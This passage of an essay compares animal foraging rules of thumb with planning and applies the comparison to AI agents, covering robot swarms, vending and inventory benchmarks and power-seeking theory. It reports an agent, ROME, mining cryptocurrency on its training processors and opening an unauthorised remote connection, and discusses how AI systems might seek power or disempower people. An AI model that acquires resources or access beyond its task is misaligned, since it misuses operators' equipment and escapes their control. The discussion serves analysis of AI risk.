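$$p(\text{return}) = \sum_{j=0}^{c}\frac{\lambda^j e^{-\lambda}}{j!}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how many items a robot must detect to be likely to return. If $\lambda$ is 4, a robot that detected two items returns 24% of the time, and one that detected six returns 89% of the time. This resembles the wasp's incremental rule.

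The controller has seven adjustable numbers of this kind. Li and colleagues tuned them with a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and varies them over successive generations. The search used 600 hours of simulated foraging, all with six robots and one type of layout in an arena 8 metres wide.

In the other version, a language model, GPT-5 mini, made three of the decisions: where a robot should go after a delivery, where it should go after returning empty-handed, and whether it should give up after a minute without a find. The ordinary controller still handled movement, sensing and scent trails. Each robot consulted the model separately, about once a minute, using only its own information and the shared trails.

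Li and colleagues tested both versions in 36 set-ups, with 10 trials of 20 minutes in each. The version with the language model collected more items in 33 of them. Across all the set-ups, it collected an average of 70% more, or about 23 more items per trial. The advantage was 142% when the items lay in four equal clusters, 49% when the clusters varied in size, and 19% when the items lay at random. The tuned controller collected more only in the largest arena with random items, by at most 7%.

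The pattern across layouts makes sense, because deciding whether to return to a site matters most when food is clumped. But the experiment isn't a clean test of flexible choice against tuned rules, because the tuned controller was run in 35 set-ups it hadn't been tuned for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 70% partly reflects this, and estimate that tuning the controller for every set-up would take 21,600 hours of simulation.

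Poor tuning for new conditions can't fully explain the difference, since the language model also did better in the set-up used for tuning. In every set-up, the model could also respond to an unsuccessful search by sending a robot back to the last place where it had found something, an option the standard controller lacks at that point. The two versions also used different triggers for giving up. A hand-written rule with the same options and triggers might have closed much of the gap.

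The language model's success also doesn't show that it planned. In one example from Li and colleagues, a robot had just found a fairly dense group of items and there were no trails to follow, so the model sent it back to the same place. The rule "return if the last site was rich and there is no trail" would lead to the same choice. A useful next step would be to record a few thousand of the model's choices and fit a short list of such rules to them. If robots following those rules collected as much as robots directed by the model, the model's contribution would have been to supply a good rule for each set-up without any tuning.

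### Running a vending business

Simulated businesses test agents over much longer periods, and early agents could fail badly. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run of about 18 simulated days in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed a single vending machine. The model treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and could not restock the machine. It then looked for a nonexistent support team and sent a notice that the business was closing.

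Newer models are more reliable, but most still do worse than a fairly simple rule. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) had five current models each run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The agents started with 40,000 yuan. They chose products and prices, ordered stock three days ahead and paid 35 yuan for each visit to refill a machine. The simulation drew on six months of sales records from a real vending company.

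The rule they competed with estimates demand from the last 30 days and sets a stock target $S$ for each product using a standard formula from inventory management:

$$P(\text{demand} \le S) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

Here $c_u$ is the profit lost when a customer finds the product sold out, and $c_o$ is the cost of a unit left unsold. If a missed sale loses 3 yuan and a leftover unit costs 1, the shop should hold enough to meet demand 75% of the time. If demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 120 units. The rule is to refill machines weekly and adjust prices by small trials. It is more elaborate than a wasp's leaving rule and uses a forecast of demand, but it doesn't compare courses of action.

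The table shows the final value of each business in thousands of yuan, counting cash and unexpired stock. The models' figures are averages over three runs.

| Decision-maker | Final value | Standard deviation | Gain as share of the rule's gain | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 158% | 89% |
| Stock-control rule | 211 | – | 100% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 63% | 61% |
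| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 55% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 37% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 30% | 42% |

All 15 runs made money. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. Nobody calculated the best possible result, so its score can't be called near-optimal. All the runs took place in the same simulated world, and Shi and colleagues could not use real data to check its assumptions about how customers respond to prices.

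GPT-6.1 Sol may have won partly because it kept its shelves fuller. Customers in the simulation prefer well-stocked machines, and a rule that sets its targets from past sales can miss the extra sales that more stock would bring. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also kept its shelves full and finished well below the rule, partly because its warehouse and refilling costs rose with its sales. GPT-6.1 Sol won even though it chose slightly less profitable products than the rule and set prices further from the best ones for its stock.

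Several of the failures look like routines that continued after they stopped being useful. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. The order included a product that wasn't selling, and the warehouse eventually held 2,158 units of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to add four items to a machine that had been visited the day before and had earned only about 5 yuan since. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later.

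Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the warehouse held suitable products.

The agents did not clearly improve with experience either. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changes in season and stock could explain some of this, but the agents showed little sign of using six months of sales data to improve their policy.

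### Using the model to write the rule

A language model can share decisions with a simple rule. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares several ways of combining the two in a simpler problem, where a shop decides how much of one product to order each period. The rule sets a target stock level from past demand and orders enough to reach it, up to a cap. The model can place the order alone, estimate the numbers that go into the rule, or adjust the rule's recommendation.

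*SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores on this problem and adds an approach in which a language model helps design the whole policy in advance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Stock rule alone | 0.445 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.460 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.495 |
| Gemini 3 Flash supplies numbers to the rule | 0.501 |
| Gemini 3 Flash revises the rule's orders | 0.538 |
| Policy designed in advance | 0.631 |

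Scores differed widely between the six types of problem, which the averages don't show. The rule alone beat Gemini 3 Flash alone on two types but scored only 0.11 on another, where Gemini scored 0.39. A combination could therefore draw on the strengths of both. The policy designed in advance scored highest on all six.

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) analyses a stock rule that a language model wrote for a related problem. Many such rules order

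$$q = \min\{c,\; \max(0,\; T - P)\},$$

where $T$ is the target, $P$ is a measure of current stock and $c$ is the most the shop may order. The usual rule sets $P$ to the stock on the shelf plus everything on its way. The language model's rule instead estimates how much usable stock will remain when the new order arrives, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

$$P = \hat m - k\sqrt{\hat v}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the expected remaining stock, $\hat v$ is its variance and $k$ sets the size of the margin. With a target of 100, an expected stock of 70, a standard deviation of 10 and $k = 0.5$, the shop orders 35 units instead of 30.

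Once the model has written this rule, the shop can follow it without consulting the model again. The model has fitted a procedure to the shop's environment in advance, roughly as natural selection does for a wasp. An observer who saw only the shop's orders would find no planning at the moment of choice, even if designing the rule had taken a good deal of reasoning.

### Computing power nobody had asked for

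In all these experiments, gathering resources was the task or an obvious part of it. *Let It Flow*, a technical report by the developers of an agent called ROME, documents a case in which it wasn't. They trained ROME to write software and operate a computer.

During training, the cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred over several runs. *Let It Flow* (2025) states that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the logs showed the agent starting the actions responsible. The agent had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened an unauthorised remote connection to an outside computer. The task prompts didn't ask for either action, and the tasks didn't require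 them.

The matching logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, although the only account comes from its developers. The developers do not say how often the mining happened, how long it lasted or whether it earned anything.

The published record does not show that the agent had a plan. It quotes none of the agent's written reasoning and describes no attempt to use the proceeds from mining. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the events served a further goal, but the report does not identify one, and mining would have taken computing power away from training.

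A habit could explain the mining at least as well. A model trained on a lot of public code has probably been trained on mining software, and reinforcement learning can strengthen an irrelevant action that happens during a successful run. Alternatively, the agent might have worked out that money or computing power would be useful later. Evidence for that would include steps to prepare for the mining or a later attempt to spend what it earned.

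## When a simple rule keeps up with a planner, and when it falls behind

Four features help explain why simple rules do well in some of the cases so far and badly in others. One is how flat the optimum is, meaning how little intake a forager loses when a number in its rule is slightly wrong. The others are how much the patches vary, how the rule got its settings, and whether the environment still resembles the one those settings came from.

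| Case | Patches | Loss from a somewhat wrong setting | Source of the setting | Conditions since then | Share of maximum intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock set to 12 seconds | All alike | 3% for staying 12 s instead of 8.6 | Chosen by hand | Works with 5 or 20 s of travel | 97–98% |
| Woodpeckers on artificial trees | Empty or well stocked, outwardly identical | About 3% for leaving after two empty holes instead of three | Probably experience on the site | Unchanged | Over 94% |
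| Neural networks with two patches | Alike | 2% for staying 122 steps instead of 91 | Reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Under 98% |
| People fishing, nearly even ponds | 9 or 10 fish in each | 8–9% for staying 168 s instead of 100 | Habit and up to 45 minutes of practice | New to the players | 84% |
| People fishing, clumped ponds | A few very rich, many poor | Not calculated | Habit and up to 45 minutes of practice | New to the players | 72–73% |
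| Green's forager that ignores its finds | A few rich, many empty | 1% for using the large-patch rule in small patches | Calculation | Unchanged | 57% |

The optimum is fairly flat in every case where it has been calculated, meaning that small departures from it reduce intake only slightly. This holds even in the last row, where the forager does worst. A flat optimum can make up for an imprecise number in a rule, but Green's forager shows that it can't make up for a missing cue.

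These cases differ in too many ways to show what each feature contributes, but a worked example can change one feature at a time.

### Rich and poor patches

This example keeps the earlier 5 seconds of travel and average of 100 units per patch, but half the patches hold 180 units and half hold 20. After $T$ seconds in either kind, the forager has taken a share $1 - e^{-T/10}$ of the food, so on arrival it gets 18 units a second in a rich patch and 2 in a poor one.

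The best policy is to skip the poor patches. The forager then makes two journeys for every patch it feeds in, so its intake rate is

$$R(T) = \frac{180\,(1 - e^{-T/10})}{T + 10}.$$

The intake rate peaks at 5.72 units a second when the forager stays for 11.5 seconds. A poor patch never yields more than 2 units a second, so the forager does better by skipping it.

| Rule | Stay in a rich patch | Stay in a poor patch | Units per second | Share of maximum |
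|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 11.5 s | 0 s | 5.72 | 100% |
| Leave when the rate falls to 8 | 8.1 s | 0 s | 5.52 | 97% |
| Leave when the rate falls to 4 | 15.0 s | 0 s | 5.59 | 98% |
| Leave when the rate falls to 1 | 28.9 s | 6.9 s | 3.93 | 69% |
| Best fixed stay | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | 4.24 | 74% |
| Best fixed number (13.5 units) | 0.8 s | 11.2 s | 1.23 | 21% |

Staying a fixed time in every patch gives the same intake as it did when all the patches were alike, because the average patch still yields the same amount. That intake was the best possible then, but it is only 74% of the maximum now that the patches differ, because a forager can do better by being selective.

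A threshold of 4 units a second is about 30% too low, but it reduces the forager's intake by only 2%. A threshold of 1 reduces intake much more, because below 2 units a second the forager starts working through poor patches as well.

The fixed-number rule makes a forager stay longer in poor patches than in rich ones, which is the opposite of what it should do. A forager that leaves after 13.5 units abandons a rich patch almost immediately but spends 11 seconds collecting the same amount from a poor one. If it waited for more than 20 units, it would never leave its first poor patch.

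The example favours the threshold rule by assuming that the forager can sense a patch's quality at once. If the forager needs 2 seconds in a poor patch to recognise it, it can reach at most 94% of the maximum. If it needs 5 seconds, that falls to 87%. The threshold rule still does better than the fixed stay until inspection takes about 11 seconds.

A planner that can't see what a patch contains must also spend time inspecting it. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, modelled an ideal forager that knows what kinds of patch exist and updates its beliefs correctly after every find and every wait. In uncertain or poor environments, even this forager stays longer in poor patches and leaves rich ones earlier than the marginal value theorem prescribes. A simple rule should therefore be judged against what a planner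 could achieve with the same information, which may be well below the theorem's maximum.

### Counting finds or timing the gaps

*Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) examines which simple rule is best as patches become more varied. In its model, a forager finds food one item at a time at random moments, and each find lowers the rate of finding the next. The paper compares each forager's intake with that of an "oracle", which knows the type of every patch as soon as it enters.

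They described all the usual leaving rules with one function, $g(k)$, which is how long the forager will wait without food after its $k$-th find before leaving. If $g(k)$ is the same for every $k$, the forager has a fixed giving-up time. If $g(k)$ is very large up to some number of finds and then drops to zero, the forager leaves after that number of finds. An incremental rule has a $g(k)$ that rises with each find, and a decremental rule has one that falls. This makes it possible to search the whole family for the best rule instead of testing only a few named ones.

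When every patch holds ten items, the best rule amounts to leaving after finding a set number of them, and it gets 99.9% of what the oracle gets. I estimate from the reported results that it is best to leave after eight, with seven almost as good.

 

Kilpatrick and El Hady then made half the family of patches richer and the other poorer while keeping the average the same. The starting rates were

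$$\lambda = 2.5\,(1 \pm d),$$

where $d$ is the spread. Counting got steadily worse as $d$ grew, falling to 27% of the oracle's intake, while the best fixed giving-up time stayed near 89%. The two were equal at $d = 0.241$. Above that, when richness varies by more than about a quarter either side of the average, a forager does better to time the gaps.

Counting fails when patches vary widely. Suppose half the patches hold 18 items and half hold 2. A forager that only counts can't wait for a third item, because it would never leave a poor patch. Its best rule is to leave after 2 items, so it leaves 16 items behind in every rich patch and earns 27% of the oracle's intake. A long gap between finds, by contrast, is a good sign of a poor patch however many items the forager has already found.

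The result agrees with earlier theory about how parasitoid wasps should respond to evenly spread and clumped hosts, and it also shows how large the change is. Kilpatrick and El Hady suggest that a forager that sometimes shortens its stay after a find and sometimes lengthens it may be tracking how much its patches vary. This could apply to *Aphidius rhopalosiphi*, the wasp that switches with experience, but nobody has tested whether it does. The figure of a quarter is for patches that average ten items and take five units of time to reach, and it may well differ under other conditions.

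The best rule for varied patches changes the giving-up time, $g(k)$, with the number of items found, $k$. When rich patches held 16 items and poor ones 4, the best $g(k)$ was short for the first few finds and jumped about tenfold after the fifth. Only a rich patch can yield a fifth item, so the forager can then safely wait longer. This rule earned 95.3% of the oracle's intake without representing patch types, but a forager would still need some way to acquire the threshold of five.

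### Learning a rule or learning the habitat

Kilpatrick and El Hady also compared two ways a forager could learn when to leave a patch. The first forager estimated how rich the two kinds of patch were and which kind it was in, and left when its expected intake fell below its running estimate of the average. The second chose giving-up times from a fixed list, without estimating anything about the patches. It usually picked the time with the best record, and updated that record according to how well each visit went.

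The habitat learner ended up with 95–96% of the oracle's intake, and the reward learner with 74–80%. This gap of about 20 percentage points is far larger than the differences between good rules. The best giving-up time available would have achieved about 89%, so much of the reward learner's shortfall came from failing to find it. A flat optimum helps a forager that is already near the best setting, but is much less helpful to one that has to find that setting from noisy experience, because neighbouring settings give nearly the same results and which one looks better depends on luck.

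The reward learner also learned rather poorly. It scored each giving-up time by averaging the intake rates of single visits, which can mislead. If one visit brings 12 items in 12 seconds and another brings none in 8 seconds, the average of the two rates is 0.5 items a second, but the overall rate is 12 items in 20 seconds, or 0.6. A learner that scored long runs of visits might do better, so the 20 points measure the advantage over one simple learner. An animal that inherits a good setting also doesn't have to search for it.

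The habitat learner also had an advantage when travel became longer or shorter. A rule whose number stayed fixed at the old best value lost more than a tenth of the attainable intake in either case. The habitat learner only had to update its estimate of the average, because its beliefs about the patches were still correct. DreamerV2 learned faster than PPO, which is consistent with this, though the reservations about that comparison still apply.

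A model helps a forager only if it is roughly right. Kilpatrick and El Hady gave a forager a firm but mistaken belief about how much each find depletes a patch. It still beat the best fixed giving-up time when its belief was between 22% too low and 47% too high. Outside that range, the fixed time did better.

The two kinds of error have different effects. In the habitat where patches hold 16 or 4 items, the rate in a rich patch starts at 4 items per unit of time and falls by 0.25 with each find. The best average intake is about 0.81 items per unit of time, so a forager that knows it is in a rich patch should leave after 13 items. If it believes that each find lowers the rate by 0.35, it leaves after 10 but still gets about 92% of the maximum intake.

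If it is instead sure that each find lowers the rate by only 0.18, it expects the rate after 16 items to be

$$4 - 16 \times 0.18 = 1.12.$$

That is above the average, so the forager stays and waits for a seventeenth item, but the patch is empty. In the simulations, only a time limit ended such visits. A real animal would presumably give up eventually, and Kilpatrick and El Hady note that the sudden collapse depends on patches running out completely.

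The range from 22% too low to 47% too high also overstates how much error the planner can tolerate, because it comes from a comparison with a fixed giving-up time, which earns 89.3%. The best rule that uses both the count and the gap earns 95.3%, and the forager with a model never got above 96.3%, so a much smaller error would wipe out the planner's advantage over that rule.

Treating a likely guess as certain can reduce a forager's intake as much as guessing wrong. When the forager used the single most likely value for depletion instead of a range, it lost only 0.3 percentage points. When it also treated the more likely patch type as certain, it lost another 8.8 points and did worse than a forager using the best giving-up time. Depletion works the same way in every patch, so a small error in estimating it matters little. But the patch type changes with every visit, and a forager that decides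 too soon that a patch is poor may leave a rich one.

A more detailed model doesn't always help a forager. When there were many types of patch and their richness varied fairly little, a forager that considered only the richest and poorest types gathered more food than one with the correct model, because two very different possibilities are quicker to tell apart than several similar ones.

### Spiders that seem to leave at random

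The crab spider studied in *Stochastic prey arrivals and crab spider giving-up times* (Kareiva, Morse and Eccleston, 1989) seems to use a poor rule of thumb. The paper cites *Imperfectly optimal animals* (Janetos and Cole, 1981) as one of the early works on rules of thumb.

The crab spider *Misumena vatia* sits on a milkweed flower head and ambushes visiting bees. Some heads attract several times as many insects as others, and which heads are best changes every few days as flowers open and fade. If no bee comes for an hour, the spider can't easily tell whether the flower head is poor or the gap is due to chance.

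Kareiva and colleagues watched 24 female spiders for two hours at a time on stems with three flower heads of different quality. On heads that no prey visited, the spiders' departures fitted a constant 6.4% chance of leaving each minute. At that rate, half would leave within 11 minutes, and a spider that had waited half an hour would be no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that had just arrived. Waiting times did not differ detectably between good and bad heads.

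In the researchers' simulations, a spider with the best fixed chance of leaving caught only a third to a half as much prey as one with the best giving-up time.

Suppose half the flower heads get four visits an hour and half get none. A spider that leaves at random spends half its time on heads with no visitors. Another spider tracks only how long it has gone without a visit, and leaves after 30 minutes. It stays an average of 96 minutes on a visited head and 30 minutes on an unvisited one, so it spends about 76% of its time where there is food.

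Within each rule, however, the exact giving-up time often made little difference. Over a wide range of conditions, the graphs of yield against giving-up time were nearly flat or so jagged that no setting clearly stood out. The peak tended to be even less distinct when prey were plentiful. Kareiva and colleagues concluded that animals may behave suboptimally because doing so hardly affects how much they catch.

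The graphs are jagged partly by chance, because each setting was tested with only 20 simulated spiders. Kareiva and colleagues chose that number because about 20 siblings might survive from a brood, which would limit how precisely natural selection can favor one setting over another. This understates the power of selection, which acts on many broods over many generations, so small differences can add up.

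A flat peak also doesn't explain why spiders would use the worse of the two rules. Earlier fieldwork had found that females which usually chose the busiest flower heads grew larger and laid more eggs, so losing half the possible catch ought to matter. Kareiva and colleagues suggested that a hungry spider might be more likely to leave than a well-fed one, in which case hunger would serve as a crude record of how good the flower head had been.

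The spiders also may not have been leaving at random. The 6.4% comes from pooling 103 waits by different spiders. If each spider had its own giving-up time, or changed it with hunger or the weather, the pooled waits could look random even though no spider decided at random when to leave.

Other foragers can also complicate a rule. Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, took the optimal solution to a game between two animals foraging together and replaced it with a much simpler rule. Simulated pairs following this rule behaved partly as the full solution predicted, but differed most noticeably when the two animals gained and lost energy at different rates.

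### When a good sign turns bad

A rule can also fail because it uses a cue that has stopped being useful. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how, when people suddenly alter an environment, an animal can keep responding to a cue that used to lead to good outcomes and survive or reproduce less well as a result. The paper calls this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap when the animal is choosing where to live or feed.

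Suppose the rich patches in the earlier example have a green mark and the poor ones don't. A forager that feeds only at marked patches, for 11.5 seconds each, takes in 5.72 units a second. If the rich and poor patches then swap marks, the same forager takes in only 0.64. A forager that ignores the mark and stays 8.6 seconds at every patch takes in 4.24 both before and after the swap.

Following the mark is better than ignoring it only if the mark is right at least about 71% of the time. A forager that ignores the mark and leaves when its intake falls to 4 units a second gets 5.59 however reliable the mark is, because it responds to the food itself. Cues that work from a distance save time, but they are also the ones that can stop indicating what they used to.

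Robertson and Blumstein (2019) note that in the worst ecological traps, animals prefer the option that is worst for them. For example, according to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, some aquatic insects are attracted to roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do. They lay their eggs there, and the eggs die. Scientific American reports that ecologists have identified more than two dozen ecological traps since 2000.

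For *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017) fitted satellite trackers to 54 young African penguins from eight colonies in Namibia and South Africa. The penguins travelled long distances to cool water with a lot of chlorophyll, a sign of abundant plankton. Sardines and anchovies eat plankton, so such water used to be a good place to find them.

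Off Namibia and western South Africa, the plankton remains but most of the fish are gone, because overfishing and environmental change have reduced the stocks or shifted them east. Young penguins from the Western Cape and Namibia still go to the old feeding grounds. Penguins from the Eastern Cape also prefer cool, productive water, but in their region that preference still leads them to places with fish.

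To estimate the damage, Sherley and colleagues modelled the Western Cape population from 2004 to 2015. The model ended with 2,531 breeding pairs when 19% of juveniles survived each year, as observed after 2001, and with 5,026 when 50% survived, the average before 2001.

The comparison probably gives a fair idea of how serious the trap is, but it doesn't isolate the trap's effect. The higher survival rate comes from earlier years, when other conditions may also have been better, and not from penguins that avoided the old feeding grounds in the same period. Even without the trap, the modelled population shrank by about 16% a year, compared with 21% with it.

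Sherley and colleagues thought that adults had escaped, perhaps because penguins learn over the years where to find food, but the evidence is mixed. *Important marine areas for endangered African penguins* reports that after moulting, adults from Dassen Island, in the Western Cape, mostly went north of St Helena Bay, an important spawning area for sardines before the fish moved. Adults therefore still use the area, though they may find enough to eat there at that time of year.

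Anything an adult has learned does little to help its young. Sherley told Scientific American that the survivors return south and then have chicks that fall into the same trap. Natural selection could eventually change the preference, and Fletcher et al. (2012) argue from a theoretical model that rapid evolution may save many trapped populations. But Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can become too small to recover before it adapts.

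### A planner with an out-of-date model

A planner would not necessarily do better than the penguins. If its model links cool, green water with fish, it will expect to eat better there than elsewhere and swim to the same empty sea. In the example with marked patches, a planner with the old model skips the unmarked ones and gets 0.64 units a second, the same as the forager using the rule.

The planner has an advantage because it can check its prediction against what it catches. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the water holds fish, and expects to catch nothing on a quarter of days even if it does. The odds start at 99 to 1, and each day without a catch divides them by four. After three such days, the planner still thinks the water probably holds fish, but after four it is only 28% sure. If it had started 99.99% sure, it would have taken seven such days to decide that the water was probably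 empty. If it had been certain, it would never have changed its mind, like the forager waiting for a seventeenth item.

A forager with the rule "leave after four days without a fish" would leave at the same time as the first planner. Both leave because they respond to the lack of fish and not only to the colour of the water.

After four empty days, the rule sends the forager to the next stretch of green water, where it waits another four days. A planner that has concluded that green water no longer means fish can avoid all such water. Whether it draws that conclusion depends on its model, because four empty days might equally mean that this one stretch has been fished out.

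The planner also needs to know of a better place to go. If it has always believed that warm water has no fish, it has had no reason to go there, and so no experience that could correct the belief. A forager that sometimes wanders at random might find the fish first.

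## What the animal evidence shows about AI agents, and where the comparison breaks down

Could an AI agent with no plan to acquire resources still acquire a high share of what a planner with the same information would get? Such an agent may plan other things. For example, a language-model agent could plan a programming task in detail but acquire extra computing time purely out of habit.

The animal evidence bears on this less directly than it seems to. Wasps find hosts because natural selection favoured those that did, and the two-patch networks stayed in patches because engineers rewarded them for it. If engineers reward an agent for writing software, a habit of acquiring things would have to arise as a by-product. Whether that would happen is a separate question from how much the agent would then gather.

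### Learned habits might be enough

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how reward builds up human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Many AI agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, so they might develop similar habits.

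Through a habit of this kind, an animal or AI agent can come to value a means to a goal without looking ahead to the goal. Lind's simulated raven, for example, came to prefer a stone because stones eventually led to food. An AI agent might come to value computing time in the same way if it often finished tasks after getting more of it. It might then take computing time whenever it could, even for a task that didn't need it.

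Shard theory can also support the opposite expectation, because an agent with many competing habits may not pursue any of them for long. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that training selects habits for their usefulness, and that useful habits may include dangerous ways of gaining power.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result that covers many kinds of decision-maker, including some that do not try to get the best outcome. Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible assignments. The table shows how many of the six favour survival under each of four rules.

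| Rule for choosing an outcome | More likely to live | Equally likely | More likely to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Averaged over the six assignments, Pac-Man survives two thirds of the time under every rule, because shuffling the values makes the three outcomes equally likely and he is alive in two of them.

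For the general result, let $\theta$ be the settings of a decision-making procedure, such as the values it gives to outcomes. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the chance that it produces an outcome in the set $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to a set $B$ if each arrangement of the settings that favours $A$ has $n$ rearrangements of its own that favour $B$. Among all the arrangements of the same settings, it then follows that

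$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) > p(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) < p(A\mid\theta)\}.$$

In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2. An agent that stays alive and keeps its options open can usually reach more outcomes, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power.

The theorem applies only if the procedure could have the rearranged settings. It also excludes a "stubborn" procedure that always goes left, because no rearrangement of its settings makes it favour survival. The conclusion about power further requires that the procedure can be retargeted to different final outcomes; responding to the rewards of single actions is not enough. Suppose a game character has five possible first moves and only climbing down a ladder will keep it alive. If the agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, and those rewards are shuffled,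 it will climb down only one time in five.

A habit can still meet these conditions, because Turner and Tadepalli apply them to the training process. Suppose that when keys are rewarded more than swords, training produces an agent that stays in one room to collect a key. If swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves the room to collect a sword, the process is retargetable, even if both agents only react to what they see.

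But the theorem covers only which outcomes an agent tends to reach, not how much it gathers. Even the random rule in the table tends to keep Pac-Man alive, though it would collect things poorly. The evidence that a simple rule can gather nearly as much as a planner comes from cases such as Lima's woodpeckers, and it applies only to a narrow task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the counting itself. He addresses a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, but expects many of his points to apply to the retargetability result, which extends it. Suppose engineers replace an agent's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland. If Pac-Man had seven Dreamland states to choose from as well as the ghost and the two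 fruits, and his values were shuffled, he would choose Dreamland seven times in ten.

Thorstad argues that either the counting is right, and engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, and the number of states is a poor guide to its choices. He also objects that training does not set an agent's values at random. Similarly, a person who helps an old woman across the road didn't escape becoming someone who robs her by luck alone, however many crimes were possible.

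This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer it by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They argue that if training picks one of these goals at random, incentives to seek power are still likely in new situations. But their result assumes that the agent learns a goal, so it does not cover an agent that has only habits.

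Natural selection shaped each rule for a particular purpose, so the animal cases avoid the problem of shuffled values. For the same reason, they aren't evidence that agents with all sorts of goals would acquire resources.

### Large gains might need a plan

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies only to AI systems that plan. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, business strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith argued that some of these systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

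Planning matters to the argument because power is useful for many objectives, and an agent has to work out that power is useful before this can give it a reason to act. Carlsmith considers an alternative based on how training might generalise to new situations, but thinks the argument is strongest if the system plans.

Another reason to expect planning to matter is that large gains may depend on long sequences of actions that the agent has never tried. Suppose a gain takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from five options, with no reward until the last. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from. If every correct action were rewarded immediately, the agent could learn them one at a time in about 50 tries. A planner with a correct model could find the whole sequence before acting.

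Turner and Tadepalli describe a real example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player crosses deadly rooms to collect treasure and rewards are rare. A learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so rewards in the other rooms could not affect what it learned. Go-Explore, which explores more widely and remembers how to return to places it has found, did much better. Better exploration can sometimes replace planning, if the agent is allowed millions of failures.

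Novelty is a bigger obstacle for a habit than the number of steps. The solitary wasps that Fabre studied stock their nests through a long inborn sequence, but a small change can disrupt it. Language models have an advantage with novelty because they learn from written accounts of what many people have done. An action that is new to the agent may be common in its training data, as cryptocurrency mining probably was for ROME.

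In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli thought it was not yet dangerous to train an agent to complete a task, because agents could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. ROME's mining and unauthorised remote connection fall well short of resisting designers in that way, but they show an agent carrying out several unrequested steps with real equipment.

The vending-machine experiment gives mixed evidence on whether planning helps. The stock-control rule beat four of the five language models. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule, possibly because it planned, but nobody tested this.

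Carlsmith also thinks people can more easily contain a system that does not seek power, because the harm it can do is limited by the power it already has. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it. He notes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison, though they lack the intelligence he has in mind. A computer virus can also spread to many computers without a plan, which is a good reason not to rely too much on the absence of one.

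Part of the disagreement with the habit view is about what "planner" means. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it behaves enough like one for people to predict it on that basis. A 12-second clock fails this test because it doesn't respond when travel takes longer. A collection of habits that matched a planner across many new situations would pass. He also points out that complex thought consists of many simple steps, so an agent built from "if-then" rules may still be able to plan.

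### Habits might turn into plans

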